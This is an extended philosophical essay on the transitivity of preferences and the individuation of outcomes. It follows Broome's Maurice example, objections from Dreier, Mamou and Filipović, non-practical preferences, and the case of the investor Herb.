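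Other theorists had worried about emptiness before Broome. Baccelli and Mongin trace the worry to decision theorists discussing choices between gambles, where one can protect an axiom by adding the gambler's feelings to the prizes. Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that under this treatment "no longer is zero the same as zero". Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that a theory without limits on how to interpret outcomes is empty, both as a description of what people do and as a guide to what they should do. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson wanted some balance between redefining the outcomes and letting a violation stand. Broome added the question of what a theorist must believe about rationality to strike that balance, and argued that a moderate Humean cannot believe it.

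Baccelli and Mongin have a further complaint, which applies even to well-motivated redescriptions. They would like the axiom to imply the puzzling preference once the case is redescribed, so that the case supports the axiom. Redescription usually shows only that the preference is consistent with the axiom. Given that Maurice prefers H(R) to R and R to M, transitivity permits him to prefer M to H(M) but does not imply that he does. This standard may be too high for transitivity, which was never supposed to explain why anyone dislikes being a coward. Still, redescribing a case so that it no longer violates an axiom does not by itself make the case evidence for the axiom.

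### Justifiers and required indifference

Maurice's defence works because H(R) and H(M) are different outcomes and he is not indifferent between them. Broome therefore thinks a limit could be set on either condition.

One is the principle that a theorist should count two outcomes as distinct when they differ "in a way that makes it rational" to prefer one of them, and as a single outcome otherwise. Broome calls such a difference a justifier. If there is no justifier between H(R) and H(M), they are the same outcome, staying at home, and Maurice's preferences are cyclic after all.

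The other remedy lets Maurice distinguish outcomes as finely as he likes but limits what he may prefer. Rationality requires him to be indifferent between two outcomes if they do not differ in a justifier. Suppose again that H(R) and H(M) do not differ in one. Maurice prefers H(R) to R, R to M, and M to H(M), so transitivity requires him to prefer H(R) to H(M). But the first requirement is that he be indifferent between them, so his preferences must violate one requirement or the other, and he is irrational.

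The same people are at fault under either remedy. Maurice is at fault under both if there is no justifier, and under neither if there is one. Broome therefore treats the remedies as one condition, and writes in a passage that Filipović quotes that "a justifier is simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference".

Either remedy restores the constraint on preferences that labelling removed. If the two labelled versions of each option (home, Rome and mountaineering) do not differ in a justifier, an agent must rank them equally. The six alternatives then take up at most three places in the ranking, and only the original six patterns fit.

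But if the two versions of home differ in a justifier, and nothing else does, all eight patterns fit again, including the reverse of Maurice's cycle. Someone with the reverse cycle prefers Rome to home, mountaineering to Rome, and home to mountaineering. Their ranking would be H(M) ≻ M ≻ R ≻ H(R), with the cowardly way of staying at home at the top and the innocent way at the bottom. Broome's principle, as he words it, depends only on whether a preference between the two versions would be rational, but cowardice seems to make a preference rational in only one direction. To exclude the reverse cycle, Broome would need to add that a justifier supports a preference in a particular direction.

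Broome's wider theory is about how good outcomes are, and for him a fact about an outcome can be a justifier if it changes how good the outcome is. So if staying at home after refusing the mountains is cowardly, Maurice has a justifier. It is not enough for the comparison to make him think of something. Filipović notes that in another example Broome refuses to split an outcome because the different alternatives only bring different considerations to mind and leave the outcome just as good.

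A moderate Humean cannot accept a requirement of indifference, because it condemns particular preferences. It forbids Maurice to prefer H(R) to H(M), whatever his other preferences are. Applying the principle about counting outcomes requires a view about which differences make a preference rational, so the principle is less neutral than it looks. On the Humean view no preference is irrational, so any difference can justify one. The principle then allows outcomes to be split by any difference, and transitivity again rules nothing out. If the Humean instead adopts someone else's shorter list of differences that justify a preference, they accept the judgements that Humeans reject.

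### The argument against the moderate Humean

Broome's case can be set out in eight steps.

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home, for the reasons he gives, and he is not irrational.
3. So theorists must sometimes count what looks like one outcome as two.
4. If they may do this without limit, every pattern of practical preferences fits a transitive ranking.
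5. The only ways to set a limit are to distinguish outcomes by justifiers alone or to require indifference where there is no justifier.
6. A moderate Humean can accept neither.
7. So, for a moderate Humean, transitivity rules out no pattern of practical preferences.
8. Someone who can rule out no pattern of practical preferences has no position distinct from the extreme Humean's, at least where choices are concerned.

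Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one or give up Humeanism, and he gives it up. His argument covers only transitivity, but Filipović points out that the same problem affects other axioms of expected utility theory, so a Humean could not avoid it by dropping transitivity and keeping the rest.

Step 4 is the counting result, so critics have to reject a different step. They could reject step 2 and call Maurice irrational. Filipović thinks this reply would be easy to accept if the example were unusual, but preferences that depend on which options are paired are common, and people often have good reasons for them. The reply is also awkward for a moderate Humean, who would have to tell Maurice that he is not allowed to care whether he stays at home innocently or as a coward.

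Filipović instead rejects step 1 as a universal rule. He thinks theorists should describe outcomes coarsely, as things a person could choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. Staying at home is then the same outcome whatever Maurice refused. Outcomes can still differ in some of their history. A stolen $100 and a gift of $100 are different outcomes, because the difference does not depend on the alternatives. On this view Maurice is rational even though his preferences are intransitive, and he might do well to take the first acceptable holiday he is offered. Filipović admits that the proposal is only a sketch, and that theorists would still have to work out which rules of choice suit which situations. The proposal also does little to help the moderate Humean, because transitivity, the Humean's best-known consistency rule, would apply only in some situations.

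Theorists who think that the agent's own attitudes can set the limit reject step 5. Baccelli and Mongin, following a classification by the philosopher Lara Buchak, describe two such proposals. One distinguishes outcomes if the agent prefers one to the other, and the second distinguishes them if they differ in properties that the agent desires or dislikes. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that the proposals differ much, because the properties that people desire are their reasons for their preferences. On either proposal, Maurice may split "home" because he minds being a coward, whether or not the theorist approves of his minding it. Filipović objects that such limits are too permissive, because the agent's interests settle both which outcomes there are and how to rank them. If an agent has a reason to rank A high in one comparison and low in another, the same reason will make "A, ranked higher" and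 "A, ranked lower" two different outcomes for that agent. This seems right about people who have reasons for their cyclic preferences, but under such a limit, preferences that are cyclic because of carelessness could still count as intransitive.

Mamou rejects step 6. Moderate Humeanism is a claim about what decision theory may require, and decision theory takes descriptions as given, so moderate Humeanism does not imply anything about which descriptions are legitimate. A separate theory of representation could restrict the splitting of outcomes, and the moderate Humean would not have to object. Filipović replies that if such a theory is based on what agents find relevant, it will allow almost any splitting, and if it overrules them, it includes claims about which differences people ought to care about. Those claims are a serious problem for Mamou's defence, because a Humean who objects to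 them inside decision theory has the same reason to object to them in a separate theory.

Dreier accepts that transitivity does not constrain practical preferences, but he thinks it can still separate the moderate Humean from the extreme one. He therefore disputes step 8 of the argument.

### Can anyone specify the justifiers?

Broome's own solution also faces a problem, because it needs an account of which differences are justifiers. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez raises this problem in *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009). According to Baccelli and Mongin, he worries that it is hard to find an independent basis for the notion of rationality used to define a justifier. To judge whether Maurice's preferences are rational, the theorist must describe the outcomes correctly, which requires already knowing whether it is rational to prefer H(R) to H(M).

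The difficulty is hard to see in the cowardice example because most people agree that cowardice is bad. Filipović, building on Bermúdez, keeps Maurice's three preferences but changes his reason for preferring mountaineering to home. If Maurice stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to go mountaineering. He would not watch anything about Rome at home, or any television in Rome. So he would feel silly only if he turned down the mountains for home, and he can split "home" into "home and feeling silly" and "home and not feeling silly".

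Maurice is right that he would feel silly. Filipović suspects that Broome would deny that this feeling is a justifier, but has little confidence in this and takes the uncertainty to be a symptom of the problem. We can settle whether the feeling is a justifier only by deciding whether it makes staying at home worse. Filipović argues that we can decide that only by deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat the two outcomes differently.

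If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why other feelings about a rejected option should not count too, including the arbitrary hatreds of Filipović's investor Herb. To exclude them, Broome would need a list of permitted feelings. If feeling silly is not a justifier, Maurice can ask why he should follow a rule that makes him give up an option he values more.

Baccelli and Mongin find an ambiguity in the definition. "Makes it rational" could mean only that the preference coheres with the agent's existing desires and beliefs. In this thin sense, Maurice has a justifier if he dislikes feeling silly, and so does anyone else with an odd dislike. In a thicker sense, the desires must also be defensible. For the polite guest, this would mean asking whether politeness was appropriate at that table, and perhaps what justifies politeness as an institution. Most decision theorists use only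 the thin sense. Broome needs the thick one, because the thin one would allow almost any cycle to count as rational.

The circularity may be less serious than Bermúdez and Filipović suggest, because someone with an independent theory of what is good could use that theory to identify justifiers. On many such theories, an unpleasant feeling makes an outcome slightly worse, so feeling silly would count for a little, whatever anyone had already concluded about Maurice's preferences. But Bermúdez has a reason to distrust this approach. According to the review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the relation of one outcome being better than another cannot guide action, because people cannot use it in practical reasoning.

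Even with a theory of the good, justifiers would vary with circumstances. Whether it is cowardly to refuse a climb depends on the weather, the climber's experience and what the people around him regard as cowardly. Filipović infers that two people could have the same preferences and reason in the same way, yet one could be rational and the other not, because of where they live. Rationality would then depend on more than how well a person's attitudes fit together. Broome can accept this, since he has already given up the view that rationality is only consistency. But the principle he ends up defending is that preferences should be transitive when we describe the outcomes correctly, and Filipović doubts that this is as obvious as the simpler principle that preferences should be transitive.

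Dreier objects that a justifier can be present without having moved the agent. Another Maurice might make the same three choices even though he has never thought about cowardice and wouldn't mind it if he did. If refusing the mountains really is cowardly, his two ways of staying at home still differ in a justifier, so under Broome's principle they are two outcomes and his choices don't violate transitivity. Dreier thinks the violation might nevertheless be real, because this Maurice lacks the preference that would explain it away. Baccelli and Mongin consider this the most serious objection to individuating outcomes by justifiers.

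These objections weaken Broome's remedy more than they weaken his argument against the moderate Humean. Even if nobody can specify the justifiers, the proof that unlimited splitting of outcomes makes transitivity empty is unaffected, so the moderate Humean still needs some other limit on splitting. The case of the second Maurice is more promising for a Humean. It suggests that some redescriptions are wrong because they attribute to the agent a preference that the agent lacks, and a Humean can object to that without calling any preference irrational.

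## Two ways of staying home: preferences that no choice can reveal

Maurice defends himself by saying that he prefers H(R), staying at home after refusing Rome, to H(M), staying at home after refusing the mountains. An observer who doubts this cannot test it by offering him a choice between the two. Maurice can end up with H(R) only if he has turned down Rome, and Rome is not an option in a choice between H(R) and H(M).

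Broome calls a preference practical if the agent could face a choice between the two alternatives, and non-practical otherwise. Maurice's preference for H(R) over Rome is practical, since he acts on it when a friend suggests Rome. A preference for H(R) over H(M) is non-practical. So is a preference for H(R) over mountaineering, because when Maurice can choose between home and mountaineering, staying home is H(M).

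A choice between H(R) and H(M) is impossible because the descriptions of the two options make it self-contradictory. Nobody can travel to ancient Rome, but a choice between a week there and a week in modern Rome still makes sense, and someone could be disposed to choose one over the other.

An experimenter might try to get around this by offering Maurice all three holidays at once. But if he stayed at home, he would have refused both Rome and the mountains, which is a third way of staying at home. The experimenter could instead let him decide on Monday whether Tuesday's choice will be between home and Rome or between home and the mountains. If Maurice picks the first, intending to stay at home, that is some evidence that he would rather not refuse the mountains. But he may feel on Monday that he is already avoiding them. He would then be choosing to stay at home after arranging not to be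 offered the mountains, which is also different from H(R).

Decision theorists have relied on preferences like these before. Filipović points out that Savage's theory includes constant acts, which lead to the same outcome whatever the state of the world. In Thoma's boat example, one outcome is a year on a storm-damaged boat, and the corresponding constant act would give the agent that outcome even if the boat was sound. Nobody could offer that act, but Savage's agent has to rank it. Someone who finds non-practical preferences suspicious, though, could reasonably respond by doubting Savage's theory too.

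### What three choices leave open

The six labelled alternatives form fifteen pairs. Maurice could face three of these as choices: H(R) against R(H), R(M) against M(R), and H(M) against M(H). The other twelve are non-practical.

Maurice's three choices fit 90 of the 720 strict rankings of the six alternatives, and these 90 differ on each of the twelve non-practical pairs. For example, 75 of them place H(R) above H(M), and 15 place it below. In those 15, Maurice prefers the cowardly way of staying at home. They still fit his choices because they rank M(H) ≻ H(M) ≻ H(R) ≻ R(H), with R(M) somewhere above M(R). These counts don't show how likely Maurice is to mind being a coward.

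So why did transitivity seem to require Maurice to prefer H(R) to H(M)? The four-outcome version of his story treats Rome as the same outcome whether he refused home or the mountains to go there, and does the same for mountaineering. It therefore assumes that he is indifferent between R(H) and R(M), and between M(R) and M(H). These are two of the twelve non-practical pairs. Once they are in place, his ranking has to be

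H(R) ≻ R(H) ~ R(M) ≻ M(R) ~ M(H) ≻ H(M),

where ~ stands for indifference, and this settles the remaining ten pairs. If we add that he is also indifferent between H(R) and H(M), no transitive ranking fits.

More generally, an agent with Maurice's cycle and a complete, transitive ranking must have at least one of three non-practical preferences: H(R) over H(M), R(M) over R(H), or M(H) over M(R). In each, the agent ranks a holiday higher when the agent chose it than when the agent refused it. If the agent had none of these preferences, the ranking would be H(R) ≻ R(H) ≽ R(M) ≻ M(R) ≽ M(H) ≻ H(M) ≽ H(R), where ≽ means "ranked at least as high as", and H(R) would rank above itself.

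A person with cyclic choices can therefore violate transitivity, but only if there are facts about these non-practical preferences and something other than choice settles them. A common definition of preference, which Broome (1999) adopts in *Ethics out of Economics* for the sake of making progress, leaves no room for such facts. On this definition, a person prefers A to B if the person would choose A when faced with a choice between them. Maurice could not face a choice between H(R) and H(M), so the definition gives him no preference between them. Broome warns that the definition needs fixing, but only because a person who is indifferent between two options will still pick one. Fixing that would not extend the definition to non-practical pairs.

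### What might settle the rest

We could ask Maurice what he prefers. He would easily understand the question, and he may say that he would much rather stay at home innocently than as a coward. His answer is evidence, but it can be true only if he has a preference to report. Once someone has pointed out the cycle, he also knows which answer will clear him of inconsistency. The renter who discovers a taste for modest living at a convenient moment is in the same position.

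He might be reporting his feelings. Perhaps he feels ashamed at the thought of staying at home as a coward, but is not bothered by the thought of doing so after refusing Rome. A Humean should like this suggestion, since Hume classed preferences with the passions. But how strongly people feel about two things is a poor guide to how they rank them. Many people dread the dentist and feel nothing much about staying in bed, yet prefer to go to the dentist. Hume himself thought that we know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel. The most obvious effect of a preference is a choice, and no one can choose between the two alternatives of a non-practical preference. Such a preference could have indirect effects, such as relief when bad weather cancels a climb, but a mild one might have none that anyone would notice.

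Maurice could also imagine making the choice. He would picture staying home when the alternative is Rome, and ask himself whether he would choose that over a mountaineering trip. Dreier relies on this method.

Or Maurice might judge that H(R) is better than H(M). People make such judgements about things they could never choose between, for example that it would have been better to be born with a good ear for music than with good eyesight. If these judgements settle preferences between the non-practical pairs, transitivity becomes a rule about which judgements of value fit together. This fits Broome's view, as Filipović reports it, that the transitivity of "better than" is a matter of logic. But the principle seems to Filipović quite unlike the law of non-contradiction, and even if it does belong to logic, he doesn't see why it should govern what people do as well as what they believe.

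Finally, a theorist could work out the non-practical preferences from the practical ones by assuming that the agent is consistent. Suppose Maurice would pay up to £50 to stay at home rather than visit Rome, £30 to visit Rome rather than climb, and £20 to climb rather than stay at home. Suppose also that each pound matters equally to him, and that he doesn't care what he refused to go to Rome or the mountains. The theorist can then add up these amounts and conclude that H(R) is worth £100 more to him than H(M).

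The sum would also come to £100 for a Maurice who made the same choices but had never thought about cowardice and would not mind it. Anyone with cyclic preferences would get a positive figure, because the calculation assumes that the preferences fit a transitive ranking and finds the gap between the two ways of staying at home that would make them fit. A theorist who used this method to test for consistency would therefore find every cycle consistent. But if we already have good reason to think that Maurice is consistent and cares about cowardice, the £100 is a reasonable estimate of how much he cares.

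### What is left for the moderate Humean

A moderate Humean faces a further restriction because no Humean can accept a requirement of indifference. Rationality therefore cannot settle any of the non-practical pairs, so a fact about what Maurice happens to prefer must settle them.

That leaves the Humean with testimony, feelings and imagined choices, as long as they are only evidence of what Maurice prefers. Judgements of betterness are harder for the Humean to use. He can treat "H(R) is better" as another way for Maurice to express his preference. But if the judgement could be mistaken, and the preference rests on it, then a critic could say that Maurice prefers the wrong thing, and the Humean has given up the claim that no single preference is irrational. Hume did allow criticism of preferences that rest on false beliefs, such as a false belief about the weather in the mountains. But a Humean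 can't extend this to beliefs about which holiday is better, because he holds that there is no fact about what is worth preferring.

Even excellent evidence would not restore a constraint on practical preferences taken by themselves. Suppose a perfect brain scanner could detect all twelve non-practical preferences. Some people who choose in a cycle would turn out to be inconsistent, but for any pattern of choices there could be someone whose non-practical preferences fit it. So Broome's conclusion in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, that a moderate Humean must allow every pattern of practical preferences, would still hold. He thinks this is enough to defeat the moderate position.

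The last step is questionable. A rule against lying excludes almost no sentence on its own, since someone could sincerely say nearly any sentence. The rule still forbids people from saying many things, because it applies to the sentence together with the speaker's beliefs. Transitivity could work the same way, by applying to a person's choices together with the preferences that no choice reveals.

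### Dreier's question to Maurice

This is roughly how Dreier defends the moderate Humean. He wants to keep a Humean theory of practical rationality and thinks decision theory must supply much of it, so he needs transitivity to place some constraint on preferences. But he also thinks Broome's requirement of indifference goes too far, because Maurice can be perfectly rational if he has reasons for his preferences.

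Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he prefers hiking to staying at home because he cares how hiking relates to that particular alternative. His preferences are rational if he does care, and irrational if he had not noticed that they form a cycle, or had noticed but did not care about the relation. On this test, the theorist does not have to decide whether cowardice is bad or whether Maurice ought to mind it.

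Filipović explains that Maurice can answer the question by imagining the choice without the cowardice and asking whether he would prefer to stay at home or go mountaineering. Mountaineering frightens him, and his only reason to go was that refusing would be cowardly. So he will presumably prefer to stay at home, as transitivity requires. If he still preferred mountaineering, his preferences would be intransitive, because he would prefer H(R) to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to H(R).

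Much of Dreier's paper defends the claim that people can know their non-practical preferences in this way, and Filipović is willing to grant it. The method is an ordinary one, since people often imagine an option without one of its features. Someone might say that they would love to live by the sea if it weren't for the winters, and nobody thinks they can have that preference only if a seaside town without winters is available to them.

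### Mauricette and Alanis

Mamou gives two cases against this criterion. In the first, Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She chooses the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because being in Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, and the old rivalry between Italy and her country makes the homesickness worse.

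If we ask Mauricette the same question as Maurice, whether she would prefer going to the mountains or staying home when her only alternative is Rome, she will probably say the mountains. She loves skiing and doesn't mind turning it down. She therefore fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable as his. Mamou concludes that an agent can be rational without passing the test.

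This refutes a criterion that consists only of Maurice's question. It is less of a problem for Dreier's general idea, since Mauricette cares how one of her choices relates to the alternative. Rome is the holiday that changes for her, so she should split Rome and not home, which gives R(M) ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R(H). Of the three non-practical preferences that could make the cycle consistent, Maurice has H(R) over H(M), and Mauricette has R(M) over R(H). We can test hers by asking whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home.

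Mamou anticipates an amendment of this sort and objects that it would require people to check all of their non-practical preferences before they could claim to be rational. Even ten holidays give 90 labelled alternatives and 4,005 pairs of alternatives, only 45 of which anyone could offer as a choice. Nobody would check the other 3,960 before booking a trip. But ordinary transitivity already applies to all 120 sets of three holidays, and nobody checks those either. People normally check for consistency when something suggests a problem, and a cycle of three choices raises only a few questions, mostly about whatever reason the agent gives for it.

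The second case is Alanis, who has the same reasons as Mauricette but would also prefer H(R) to the mountains if asked. Skiing matters less to her than the relief of escaping a homesick week in Rome. She passes Maurice's test, but Mamou thinks this does not show that she is rational, because the relation between Rome and home explains her cycle, and the test compares home with the mountains. So passing the test is not sufficient either.

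Dreier seems to have a good answer here. Alanis's relief is a feeling about staying at home when she could have gone to Rome, so she cares how staying at home relates to the alternative she refused, and her preferences fit the ranking H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M). The case looks odd because one dislike can enter the ranking in two places. We can count homesickness as making Rome worse, or relief at escaping it as making home better, and her three choices are consistent with either. But the two descriptions differ on whether she prefers H(R) to mountaineering. Her answer to that imagined choice distinguishes her from Mauricette, which their actual choices do not.

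An agent can pass a single test and still be inconsistent. Someone might say they prefer H(R) to mountaineering, then say they are indifferent between the two ways of staying at home. These answers conflict, since this person prefers mountaineering to H(M). If only home changes with the alternative, a consistent agent with a ranking like Maurice's needs three non-practical preferences: H(R) over mountaineering, Rome over H(M), and H(R) over H(M).

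Mamou's more general complaint is that Dreier puts the burden of proof on Maurice. He asks what grounds an experimenter could have, before any of these tests, for rejecting Maurice's own description of his options. Mamou accepts that a non-practical preference may be evidence that an agent is rational, but denies that it justifies the agent. He wants a theory of which features matter to the agent and how the agent represents them. Such a theory would explain why someone has such an unusual preference.

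The point about burden of proof seems separate from Dreier's criterion, which concerns what makes Maurice rational and could be correct whoever has to produce the evidence. An experimenter could believe Maurice unless there was a reason not to. The request for an explanation is harder to dismiss. When Maurice says that he prefers H(R) to H(M), we believe him because we understand what it is to dislike being a coward. If he reported the preference but offered no such reason, he would pass the test, but we would learn very little about why he chose what he did.

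### Herb passes too

Filipović's investor Herb is a similar case. Herb chooses between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and his only aim is a higher return. But he hates the idea of investing in Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, or in Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, and he likes the idea of investing in Fiat when the alternative is Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat.

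Herb can split Fiat into two options, as Maurice splits staying home. He then satisfies transitivity in Dreier's sense, provided he prefers Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault both to Volkswagen and to Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Volkswagen. Filipović thinks it plausible that he has these preferences, since he dislikes Fiat only when it appears next to Volkswagen. If anyone doubts this, we can stipulate that he has them, because a theory of ideal rationality should give the right verdict about strange agents too.

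Filipović objects that adding hypothetical preferences does not make Herb's choices between actual shares any less circular, so it does not help explain why we should now consider him rational. He also objects that such preferences could be added to any circular pattern, which leaves the theory too weak. He thinks Dreier may have the beginnings of a theory of personal consistency, but not a theory of how to decide.

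Any pattern of choice is acceptable from someone with suitable non-practical preferences, but it does not follow, as the second complaint assumes, that every agent has them. The Maurice who would not mind being a coward fails Dreier's test, and so would an investor who made Herb's cyclic choices because he had lost track of his earlier comparisons. Dreier says that the theory has practical significance because the rationality of an action depends on the preferences that motivate it, and the rationality of those preferences depends on what else the agent prefers.

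The first complaint has more force, but it is hard for a moderate Humean to make. Many people feel, as Filipović does, that Herb is irrational even if he is sincere. They presumably object to his hatreds, since these are what separate him from Maurice. But a Humean does not consider a hatred irrational in itself. Dreier's criterion gives Humeans the consistency rule they asked for, one that some people break but that rules out no single preference. People who think Herb should fail the test want a theory of rationality in which the content of his preferences matters too.

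### Breaking a rule without knowing it

Suppose Maurice cannot tell whether he minds being a coward. Each time he imagines the two ways of staying home, he gets a different answer. Does transitivity still apply to him?

A preference that is hard to discover is different from one that does not exist. Rules of consistency routinely apply to states that nobody has checked. The logician Gottlob Frege's published axioms were inconsistent for years before Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in 1901. If Maurice has a definite attitude to cowardice that he cannot identify, his preferences are likewise already consistent or inconsistent.

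Broome's later work supports this view. Broome (2023), in *Publications to 5 July 2023*, a list of his writings with short summaries, calls it a conceptual truth that rationality depends only on the mind, so that two people whose minds are exactly alike must be equally rational. This doesn't require that they, or anyone watching them, be able to find out what is in their minds. Broome also separates rationality from what a person ought to do, which depends on facts outside the mind as well. If Maurice had a hidden inconsistency, he could therefore be less than fully rational without having done anything he ought not to have done, and it would be harsh to blame him for it.

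But if Maurice has no attitude at all to some of the non-practical pairs, it matters how we state the rule. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, someone who prefers A to B and B to C is irrational to prefer C to A. In *Ethics out of Economics*, such a person must prefer A to C. If Maurice has never compared H(R) with mountaineering or H(M), he satisfies the first version because he doesn't have the preference it forbids, but he breaks the second because he lacks a preference it requires.

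Dreier needs something like the second version. He wants to count the Maurice who had not noticed the cycle as irrational, but under the first version this man could avoid irrationality by never thinking about the non-practical pairs. Someone who thought about them and found that he did not care would be irrational, because his indifference between the two ways of staying at home would conflict with his choices. A rule that excused people for not thinking would be odd. However, the second version makes almost everyone irrational, since most people have views about at most a few of the things they could never choose between.

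Under the second version, at least, Maurice can do something about a missing preference. Broome's paper *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) asks whether people can reason their way to a preference as they can to a belief. By a preference he means "a sort of comparative desire". This fits non-practical pairs better than the definition in terms of choice, because people can desire one thing more than another without being able to choose between them. He understands reasoning as following a rule that leads from some attitudes to a new one. Maurice might start from preferring H(R) to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, and come to prefer H(R) to mountaineering. The first two preferences are practical, and he can know them from his own choices. The third is non-practical.

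He would not need to check all of his preferences first, or even to believe that they ought to be transitive. Broome argues in another paper that following a rule means exercising a certain kind of disposition, and requires no belief about what one ought to do. Many people speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar, and a person could keep their preferences transitive in a similar way. So a rule can guide someone who cannot tell whether they have broken it.

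This reasoning resembles the theorist's inference from Maurice's choices to the £100, except that Maurice changes his preferences instead of guessing at them. It also makes the rule easier to satisfy. If he could acquire whatever preferences would complete his ranking, he would never have to give up a cyclic choice. But people usually can't acquire desires so easily. A man who doesn't mind being a coward may be unable to make himself prefer H(R) to H(M), and his reasoning would then have to lead him to change one of his three choices instead.

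Broome tentatively concludes that people may reason with preferences, but he finds such reasoning hard to distinguish from ordinary reasoning with beliefs about which of two things is better. Maurice might be thinking that an innocent week at home is better than a week in Rome, and a week in Rome is better than a week in the mountains, so the week at home is better than the week in the mountains. If so, his inference depends on "better than" being transitive, and the rule about preferences adds little. Humeans would have to show that desires themselves can stand in the same relation independently of beliefs about value.

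## The investor Herb: when a redescription of preferences is false

Herb passes Dreier's test if he sincerely prefers a Fiat share bought instead of Renault to a Fiat share bought instead of Volkswagen. But his story gives some reason to doubt that he has this preference. Filipović stipulates that Herb's only objective is a higher return, and also that Herb hates or likes certain pairings enough for his feelings to determine what he buys. These two stipulations seem incompatible.

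Let r(F), r(R) and r(V) be the returns Herb expects from Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. If he makes all three choices solely for the sake of return, as stipulated, then r(F) > r(R) > r(V) > r(F), which no three numbers satisfy. Splitting Fiat into two options does not help, because a Fiat share earns the same whatever else the broker had for sale. Herb escapes the cycle only if he prefers one of the two Fiats to the other, but someone who cares only about return is indifferent between them. Maurice does not face this difficulty, because his case includes no stipulation that he has only one aim.

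At least three versions of Herb fit the story. Muddled Herb cares only about return but has used a different measure for each pair: last year's growth for Fiat and Renault, dividends for Renault and Volkswagen, and a newspaper tip for Volkswagen and Fiat. Hating Herb hates certain pairings for their own sake and would accept a somewhat lower return to avoid them, so return is not quite his only aim. Biased Herb cares only about return, but seeing Fiat next to Volkswagen puts him off so much that he expects Fiat to do badly. This version fits Filipović's remark that Herb's preferences come from his feelings together with his reasoning about returns.

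All three Herbs make the same purchases, and the ranking with two Fiats fits each of them. But only hating Herb values the two Fiats differently. Muddled Herb has made a mistake. Biased Herb always prefers more money to less, but his forecast for Fiat changes from one pair to the next.

### False of Herb, or unreasonable in him

A broker who hears Herb's defence could reply, "You don't care what Fiat is next to," which disputes a fact about Herb. The broker could instead reply, "You do care, and it is costing you money," which accepts the finer description and criticises the preference. The replies are easy to confuse because both come from the feeling that Herb is making excuses. But they require different evidence, and a person who makes one has no reason to make the other.

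Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is a proposition that may affect an agent's actual preferences for the options of which it is true. A normative reason is one that may affect the preferences the agent ought to have. If someone likes to drive recklessly, the danger is a normative reason for him to stop, even if it doesn't move him. Herb's case could be the reverse, since the fact that the alternative was Volkswagen may move him without being a normative reason to avoid Fiat.

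Broome's justifiers belong with normative reasons. If hatred of a pairing is not a justifier, Broome's principle counts the two Fiats as one outcome even for the Herb who hates the pairing and ranks them differently. So the principle can rule out a description that is true of the agent. That is defensible in a theory of rationality, but it does not show that Herb has misreported his preferences.

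A moderate Humean can sometimes call Herb's preference unreasonable, because Humeans of this kind accept that people should take the means to their ends. If return is Herb's end, he should not buy the share he expects to earn less. But if he also wants to avoid a pairing for its own sake, he is trading one end against another, which Humeans permit. The criticism still applies if return has some special standing for him. Perhaps Herb is investing his daughter's savings, has resolved to go by return alone, and regards his hatreds much as a person trying to give up smoking regards a craving. The finer description is then true of him, and he fails by a standard he accepts. This is probably the most natural way to reconcile Filipović's two stipulations.

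### The properties that move Herb

On one account, whether the finer description is true depends on which features of an option attract or repel the agent. In *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, Pettit (1991) holds that people want options for the properties they expect them to have. If a theory begins with attitudes to whole outcomes, we therefore need ordinary psychology to tell when two outcomes are the same. Filipović reports that Pettit accepts the awkward consequence that decision theory is neither autonomous nor practical. On this account, there are two Fiats for Herb only if he desires or dislikes some property that one has and the other lacks.

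Dietrich and List formalize the idea. Let M be the set of propositions that motivate an agent, and let M(x) be the set of those that are true of option x. The agent's weighing relation ranks combinations of these propositions. The agent prefers x to y exactly when this relation ranks M(x) above M(y).

If M contains only propositions about return, the same members of M are true of both Fiats. M(x) and M(y) are then the same combination, so Herb cannot prefer one Fiat to the other. Broome wanted rationality to require this indifference, but here it follows from a fact about what moves Herb, so a Humean can accept it without forbidding any preference. If M also contains "the alternative was Volkswagen", the combinations differ and Herb can prefer one Fiat to the other.

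The model leaves open when a proposition belongs in M. Dietrich and List mention one account, which they call rather simplistic, on which a proposition motivates an agent if the agent distinguishes cases where it is true from cases where it is false. Nobody tracks whether the number of grains of sand in the world is odd or even, so on this account that can't motivate anyone. But the account counts too many propositions as motivating Herb, who can tell which share was next to which and whether the order form was blue. Dietrich and List also allow for a stricter definition, on which a proposition must affect what the agent prefers, and this seems to be the one we need.

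Their later paper, *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), distinguishes two ways the setting of a choice can matter. It can change which properties the agent attends to, or it can give an option a property the agent cares about, such as conforming to a norm that applies only in that setting. Either could be true of Herb. Seeing Volkswagen might remind him of Fiat's debts, which he forgets when he is looking at Renault. Or he might object to Fiat's being next to Volkswagen. Only in the second case is there a good case for treating the Fiat share as two different options. If his attention is shifting, he is ranking the same share differently depending on what he has in mind.

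An adviser could learn a good deal about Herb with ordinary questions.

| | Muddled Herb | Hating Herb | Biased Herb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees one reliable forecast for all three shares | buys the highest return from every pair | keeps his choices where the gaps are small | buys the highest return, if he believes the forecast |
| Is asked how much return he would give up to avoid a pairing he hates | none | some | none |
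| Chooses from all three shares at once | no clear prediction | probably Renault | probably Renault |

In the last row, hating Herb has Fiat next to Volkswagen and Volkswagen next to Renault, and he hates both pairings. Renault is the only share he has no bad feeling about. He likes seeing Fiat next to Renault, so the prediction depends on this liking being weaker than his hatred. The forecast is a better test, because two of the Herbs would simply follow it and the finer description is false of both.

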